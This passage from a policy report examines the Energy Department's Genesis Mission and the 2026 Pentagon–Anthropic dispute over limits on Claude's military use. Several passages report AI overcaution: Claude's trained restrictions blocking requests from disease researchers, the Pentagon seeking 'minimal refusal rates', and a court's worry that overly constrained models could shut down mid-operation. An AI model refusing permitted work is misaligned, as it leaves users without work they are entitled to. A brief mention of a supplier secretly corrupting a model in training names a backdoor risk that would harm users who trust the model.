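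The October 2026 awards are similarly specialized. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence," but the projects are on subjects such as the structure of RNA, rare-earth extraction and microchips for extreme cold.

The department's published plans show no sign that the government would train a general frontier model from scratch. The department has asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, seven machines in all according to the White House budget. By Belfield's 2024 estimate, that sum would cover the hardware for roughly one frontier training run, and the department would split the machines between the two sites.

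An agency that wanted the most capable model in Genesis would have to deal with the company that owns it, which might object to some uses. But the department could hand over its own specialized models without asking anyone outside the government.

### The weapons program's share

Within a week, on December 1, 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked companies, universities and think tanks how they could help it build and run AI on classified systems. The agency's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025) lists "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as part of its role in the mission, along with work against the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency also wanted partners to help develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering".

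The department published its first 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. How many of them were military depends on who is counting:

- Nuclear Engineering International counted three on nuclear weapons and deterrence.
- Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security.
- Eight rely on NNSA, judging by the descriptions in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The extra one, beyond the magazine's seven, would use AI to develop materials for warheads, including new ways to purify plutonium.

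Of the eight, one would help emergency teams respond to a radioactive release, and another would look for signs that a country was secretly diverting nuclear material. The most military would link the laboratories that design warheads with the factories that build them, to deliver new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

On July 22, 2026, the mission expanded beyond the Energy Department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that more than 15 agencies would take part, including the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it would turn decades of data into discoveries "to support the American warfighter". The announcement did not break down the $5 billion by agency.

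The list grew to 33 challenges, and the Pentagon is involved in at least seven. Several of these are largely civilian, such as finding new uses for existing drugs. But in one new challenge, the Pentagon and the Energy Department will use AI agents to design conventional and nuclear weapons, to cut development from years to months. The White House listed this challenge under "Building American Industrial Strength", while the Energy Department listed it under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats".

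Six of the 33 challenges now depend on NNSA, alone or with the Pentagon, down from eight of the first 26. But the department appears to have merged four of the February challenges into one, and the additions included conventional weapons for the first time. A count of titles also doesn't reflect how much money or computer time each challenge gets, so it is a weak measure of drift toward or away from military work.

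### The open competition and Livermore's ten projects

The part of Genesis open to outside applicants is almost entirely civilian. In March 2026, six Energy Department offices offered $293.76 million for research teams, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). NNSA was not one of the six, and weapons were not among the topics. The department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) confirms that the competition covered only some of the published challenges.

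Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and larger teams could win more for three years. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports 278 projects, with 168 led by universities and 87 by the department's laboratories. The largest is a $60 million project to build nuclear power plants faster and run them more cheaply. The October round added $159 million for 12 larger projects. After that round, the first year's total was 297 projects.

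Livermore will lead ten of the projects and contribute to 19 more. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore Lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the ten, and none has a weapon in its title. They include:

- faster analysis of images from the Rubin Observatory, a telescope that surveys the sky
- weather and climate models with better clouds
- the design of proteins that bind metals
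- manufacturing methods for the tiny targets that fusion lasers hit
- predictions of defects in materials for future computers

The target project overlaps most clearly with weapons work. Livermore's fusion laser needs such targets, and the lab also uses the laser to test its warhead simulation codes. Better targets would help both energy research and the arsenal. The telescope project has no such obvious connection to weapons work.

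The three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, together lead 23 of the 297 projects. Los Alamos's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) mentions national security among the fields its seven projects will advance. Sandia's *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes one of the six projects it leads as a foundation model for statistics.

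NNSA's own work is on a separate track. ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026) reported that NNSA would combine the shared AI infrastructure with research on its own missions. The titles and winners of the open projects are public, but there is no similar public list for NNSA's work.

### The budgets in the first year

The department's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, shows a much larger shift toward weapons than the list of challenges does. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026).

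| Account | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA weapons activities | $20.4bn | $27.4bn | +35% |
| All of NNSA | $25.4bn | $32.8bn | +29% |
| Office of Science | $8.25bn | $7.14bn | −13% |
| Office of AI and Quantum, which would run Genesis | none | $1.2bn | new |
| Whole department | $49.1bn | $53.9bn | +10% |

The 35% increase overstates the growth in weapons spending. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) shows that a separate law had already given weapons activities another $3.9 billion. With that money included in the 2026 total, the increase is about 13%.

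Under the budget, the department would spend 77% of its money on defense, up from 69%, in the same year that it makes AI central to its research. This does not show the military taking over the AI program, because nearly all the weapons money would pay for warheads, factories and other things that have little to do with AI, and the department counts the $1.2 billion for Genesis as civilian science.

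The effect on funding for ordinary science is more contentious. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) reported that Gil disputed accounts of his office diverting research funds to Genesis. The 2027 request would take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure money and not directly from the Office of Science. But the same budget would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, so scientists who lose grants might reasonably see a connection. Both figures are proposals for 2027, so they don't show what Gil's office did with money Congress had already provided.

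Companies and other partners have promised more. The Department of Energy (2026) put their commitments at over $800 million in July.

### How a model moves from open science to a classified network

Classification rules control where secret information may go. They don't stop public information from entering a secret network, so models can move toward the weapons program much more easily than they can move away from it. A hypothetical project shows how:

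1. A university team wins $600,000 to predict how metals crack. It trains a model on published measurements, using a national laboratory's computer.
2. The model works. Under the terms of the competition, the department may add it to the American Science Cloud, the shared system that connects the laboratories' models, data and computers.
3. The department also enters the model in a secure catalog that serves both its civilian offices and NNSA.
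4. An NNSA engineer copies the model to a classified computer and fine-tunes it on measurements of plutonium.
5. The new version stays there, because someone who questioned it cleverly might recover some of the secret data. The university team may never learn that it exists.

No official has to waive anything in this example, and the engineer uses the catalog as the department intended. This is the third degree of claim, a copy of the weights, but the handover is so routine that nobody would call it a claim. The university could try to forbid weapons use in its contract. The executive order directs the department to write standard model-sharing agreements, which could include such a term, but the order does not call for one.

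The department wants to make it easier to move between the two sides. Four of the eight NNSA challenges from February call for systems that work across different levels of classification. The emergency-response system, for example, would combine readings from radiation detectors with intelligence reports. It would need controls so that a firefighter sees the warning but not the source of the intelligence.

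Staff can still share some of the work with outsiders, either by releasing a method without the data behind it or by providing an unclassified problem that resembles the secret one. The July list describes this approach for a challenge, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to analyze software whose inner workings are undocumented. The Pentagon would advise on how well the unclassified stand-ins match its real systems.

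That challenge also resembles the telephone example from Livermore. Its purpose is defensive, to check that the software in power stations and weapons does what it should. But a tool that can reconstruct how unfamiliar software works would also help an intelligence agency break into a foreign network. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that 342 organizations gained access to the shared cloud in the first funding round.

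### The case for shared tools

The Department of Energy argues that one set of tools can serve both science and weapons work. It claims civilian benefits for most of the NNSA challenges in the February list. Software that speeds up the approval of warhead materials could do the same for aircraft parts, and a program for scheduling weapons experiments could run a drug company's laboratory. The department's *Challenges Team Fact Sheet* (2026) describes joint teams from NNSA and the civilian offices, with common standards and "shared governance".

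The laboratories' partnership with Veterans Affairs is good evidence that their computers can serve civilian purposes. It began in 2016 and has produced over 50 scientific publications, on subjects including suicide prevention and prostate cancer. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that the Department of Energy was a sensible place for Genesis because it already had the laboratories and the computers. Building a second set for civilians would be expensive, and some researchers would get nothing.

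The evidence that weapons work benefits other fields is weaker. The descriptions of NNSA's challenges include promises of tools for carmakers and shipbuilders, but no budget or date for delivering them. The medical partnership is a civilian project on a civilian laboratory's machine, so it is better evidence for sharing computers than for sharing a program with NNSA.

### What critics worry about

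Sokhansanj also thinks the two missions overlap more than the list of challenges suggests. A particle accelerator can help show how particles behave inside a weapon, and research in synthetic biology could reveal how to make a dangerous pathogen. He would spend some of the Genesis Mission's money on countermeasures and on protecting its results from hackers.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, is calmer about AI in weapons work, which he sees as the next step in decades of computing. He points out that nobody in government is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. He worries that people will treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", particularly when evaluating an attack.

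One Genesis challenge would use AI to analyze the debris from a nuclear explosion of unknown origin and identify who made the bomb. The department wants an answer much faster than today's methods allow, and according to the February description, the result should lead to "decisive American retribution". A wrong answer could therefore lead to a retaliatory strike on the wrong country. The department promises expert oversight and estimates of uncertainty, and a quick analysis might be safer than leaving a president to act on rumor. That depends on whether anyone can test the system properly, and there have been very few real cases to test it on.

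Tri-Valley CAREs, the group near Livermore, worries more about accidents. The February list included a plan to have AI handle safety analyses and paperwork at nuclear sites and cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The group warns that a mistaken summary could determine what protective equipment workers wear or whether a dangerous job goes ahead. It wants independent checks on the software and written rules for when staff may not use it. The July list no longer has a separate challenge on safety rules, but the challenge that replaced it still lists "document-heavy workflows" as a cause of delays in weapons work.

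The group also objects to how little the public can find out. Livermore has not disclosed how much money each of its ten projects will get, which buildings they will use, or whether any connects to classified work. Residents normally follow the laboratory through environmental reviews and public meetings, and neither would show what an AI system recommended on a secret network. Even someone who supports nuclear deterrence could share this objection, because it concerns whether outsiders can check the work.

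### Evidence from a program that was never civilian

By the four questions, NNSA and the Pentagon both wanted what Genesis offered, nothing barred military use, and the officials in charge had no reason to refuse. Genesis is therefore not a test of whether a firewall would hold. NNSA's quick start is not evidence of a takeover either, because the President had invited the agency. The Pentagon was also invited, since the order told the White House to bring in other agencies.

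The Genesis Mission is useful evidence of what a government builds when nobody insists on keeping civilian and weapons work separate. Within eight months, it had a joint project with the Pentagon to design weapons. Most projects in its open competition were still civilian, though, and that competition had its own money and list of topics. A mixed program can evidently keep doing civilian research through its first year, but a year is a short time, and the civilian offices depend on a budget that the same administration wants to cut.

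Like NNSA's new computers at Los Alamos, Genesis may reduce demand for a safety lab's model because it lets the weapons program draw on hundreds of outside projects through the shared cloud.

The greater risk may come from convenience. A new safety lab in the Energy Department would need computers, and the Genesis platform would be the cheapest source. If the lab joined on the same terms as everyone else, its models would go into the catalog that NNSA uses. To stay separate, the lab would need its own computers, or at least a written rule, adopted before it trained its first model, that its models never enter the catalog.

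## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Everyone in charge of the Genesis Mission welcomed the weapons program, but the Pentagon met resistance from Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to let it use Claude for two purposes. Anthropic relied on the terms of its contract, a kind of barrier that seems weakest when the government owns the lab. It never gave up those terms, and the government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using its products. The two sides were still in court in November.

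### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July its AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

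Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. After delivering the model to the Pentagon or a defense contractor, it couldn't read users' questions, change the model or switch it off. If an analyst had broken the rules, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. The Pentagon therefore already had something close to the third degree of claim, a copy of the weights.

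In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

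Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

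Hegseth suggested using the act's power over defense contracts to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions. An order to deliver the existing model on looser terms would have looked like a fairly familiar use of the act. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have compelled the company's researchers to build something new, and lawyers would probably have fought over whether the act allowed that. Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Lin later pointed out that it conflicted with the other threat, since using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger.

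Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed time to switch, like the Pentagon, six months. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense.

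The formal designation followed on March 3. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and the Treasury and State departments stopped working with the company. Yet on March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat in his assessment, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

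Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation rests on a serious argument about democracy. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and an elected president and his officials choose what to do within those limits. A company that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that choice away from people whom voters can remove.

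The Pentagon also worried about delay. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to either ban. If a ship faced a swarm of drones carrying crews, and only an automatic system could respond quickly enough, its captain couldn't wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether this counted as lethal autonomous warfare.

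Terms like these also lead to disputes about their meaning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals judges noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. The judges also noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

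Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case in more measured terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of something a mission depends on keeps control over lawful uses of it.

### Anthropic's reasons for the two bans

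Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which a mistake would be so grave, and that the company knew its models' failures better than the Pentagon did. An engine maker likewise knows when its engine will fail from heat, but it only warns the air force, which can still decide to run the engine hotter. Anthropic wanted a prohibition, which its expertise only partly supports.

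Amodei objected to surveillance uses, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully buys phone location records might have enough analysts to follow a few hundred people, while a capable model could write a profile of everyone in the records. If each step is legal, "any lawful use" permits the result. The government could reply that Congress, not a software company, should fix the law. That is reasonable in principle but offers little protection until Congress acts.

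Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular military operation. Michael's assessment claimed that Anthropic's leaders had questioned one during active fighting. Lin found that the claim referred to an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

The strongest point in Anthropic's favor is that it offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that controls only its own product and will help a customer replace it has fairly little power to block what that customer does. The Pentagon's best answer is that replacement takes time. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove it.

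### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9. One law is Section 3252 of the military title of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that foreign suppliers might tamper with military computers. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to take its case straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

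The first rulings conflicted. On March 26 Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, suspended the President's ban and Hegseth's actions under the 2010 law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts' final decisions also conflicted.

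| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice and a hearing? | No | Yes |
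| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems in place |

Lin thought the evidence of danger was weak. The Pentagon's whole case was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model after delivery, the government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt the next version before handing it over.

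That risk exists in general, because nobody can read a model's weights and be sure what it will do. But Lin observed that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which she traced to the company's public criticism. She ruled that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

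Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law obliged him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he left this out of his letters. The Pentagon's own regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

The D.C. Circuit reviewed much the same events and found "ample support" for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that a supplier's restrictions could endanger troops. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making operations fail. Katsas held that the President and the defense secretary must balance that risk against the danger of using AI too freely. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether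 Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

The laws' different wording may explain part of the split. The 2010 law is about sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin refused to treat a stubborn supplier as one. The 2018 law is broader, referring to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which the wording doesn't explain. Lin read Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" as evidence of retaliation, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had cared about the contract.

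On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's main complaint is that the ruling would let a defense secretary exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample.

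For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors. Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. The company told Lin that the full set of penalties would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but her March order suspended most of the penalties within a month.

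The Pentagon badly wanted Anthropic's model. The barrier was two contract clauses that only Anthropic could remove, and Anthropic kept them. But Anthropic could refuse only on behalf of its own model, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The clauses could therefore prevent the military from using AI in the two forbidden ways only if other companies also refused.

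### Would the military need a state lab's model?

The Pentagon has many AI models to choose from, even apart from those of the eight companies that agreed to supply its classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon then arranged to add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By early 2026 the Pentagon reported more than a million users. Most of them presumably want help with documents and computer code, which any leading commercial model can provide.

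The dispute suggests that Pentagon demand for a model from a government safety lab would be weak. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and he was willing to ban a model he had just praised. If the department can do without Claude, it can presumably do without a government model that is no better, particularly one from a lab whose researchers might raise the same objections as Anthropic.

Despite the designation, the government showed interest in Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced its program for using the model in cyber defense on April 7, about a month after the designation. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News reports from around that time said the White House budget office was drawing up procedures for agencies to use Mythos and NASA was beginning to deploy it. NSA was also using it.

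So the government was willing to overlook the dispute when Anthropic had something officials couldn't get elsewhere. They may have seen Mythos as a tool for finding and fixing flaws, which would raise fewer of the disputed questions. Even so, a government that kept seeking a model from a company it called a threat would seek a better one even if a civilian lab owned it.

Suppliers' restrictions could also make a state model attractive even if it were no more capable than a commercial one. Contract records show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should refuse as few requests as possible. An agency could want this for an innocent reason, since a model trained for the public may refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal officer, much as Claude refused some requests from disease researchers. But low refusal rates would also suit an agency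 that wanted help with things the supplier considered wrong.

A safety lab might already have a version of its model that refuses few requests, for use in its own tests. An agency could ask for that version without having to persuade a company to build one.

A state model would also address a worry the government raised in court. At oral argument in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the danger is that a private company might hide something in a model's training, the obvious remedy is for the government to train the model itself. It would then know what data was used and who had worked on the model. The model would still be unpredictable, but the Pentagon would no longer have to trust an outsider whose politics it disliked.

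The abundance reading seems the better guide to ordinary demand, as long as several companies with good models accept "any lawful use". Demand for a public model would be much stronger if it were well ahead of the market, or if the leading companies all adopted limits like Anthropic's. The second condition is more plausible than it looked in 2025. If Anthropic wins its appeal, other suppliers will have less to fear from refusing such terms, and the government will have more reason to own a model free of suppliers' conditions.

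### Why a government lab could not sue

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it is a separate legal person with rights against the government. It based its case on its First Amendment right to free speech, its Fifth Amendment right to due process, and the laws that limit what agencies may do. Trade associations, former national security officials and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it.

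The director of a government safety lab would have few of these protections. The Constitution protects people and companies from the government, and a lab is part of the government. Lin noted that the state may restrict its employees' speech in ways it could not restrict the public's. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A director who told reporters that the Pentagon's request was dangerous would risk being fired and would have a much weaker legal claim than Anthropic's.

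If the lab itself sued, it would run into an older rule that federal courts may decide only real disputes between opposing parties. Two agencies that both answer to the President usually count as the same party. In *United States v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1949), the Supreme Court restated the principle that nobody may sue themselves, but it let the case proceed because the real dispute was between the government and railroads whose fees the government considered unlawful.

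Federal law also requires the Justice Department to handle lawsuits involving the government unless another statute provides otherwise, so most agencies lack their own courtroom lawyers. A government lab that wanted to sue the Pentagon would have to request a lawyer from the Attorney General, who also represents the Pentagon.

Under Executive Order 12146, which President Carter signed in 1979, agencies whose heads the President can dismiss must submit legal disputes they can't resolve between themselves to the Attorney General before going to any court, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. In practice, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually writes the answer. Under an order from February 2025, the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law bind everyone in the executive branch. Policy disputes go to the White House.

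Suppose the Pentagon asks a safety lab in the Energy Department for its model's weights, and the lab's founding statute bans "military use". The Pentagon says it wants the model only to defend hospitals' networks, the lab's lawyers disagree, and the Attorney General has to decide what "military use" means. In Anthropic's case, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's April order in the Pentagon's favor "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, 2026). He was the Pentagon's lawyer in that case, so this was to be expected, but the same office would have to judge between the Pentagon and the lab.

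The Pentagon does not always win these disputes. In 1997 it questioned whether the Environmental Protection Agency could fine military bases under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided that the agency could, because the law clearly gave it that power. The decision is a good argument for giving a safety lab a precise statute. It is less reassuring about secret requests in wartime, when the Justice Department would be under more pressure to interpret the law loosely.

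Congress can also give an agency its own right to sue. The Tennessee Valley Authority has its own lawyers, and in 2002 a federal appeals court let it challenge an order from the Environmental Protection Agency. A safety lab could have the same power, along with a director whom the President could dismiss only for misconduct. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's ability to give officials that protection, and a director whom the President can fire at will is unlikely to keep up a lawsuit against the Pentagon.

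Outsiders might sue in the lab's place, but they would first have to show that the transfer had harmed them personally, and disapproving of it would not be enough. A university that ran the lab under contract would have a better chance, since it has its own rights and might lose staff or reputation, but it would depend on the government to renew its contract.

Outsiders would also need to know about the dispute. Anthropic did not see Michael's memo until March 19, ten days after it sued, and the public can read about the memo because the case put it on the record. The Office of Legal Counsel chooses which of its opinions to publish, so a decision giving the Pentagon a safety lab's model weights could stay secret.
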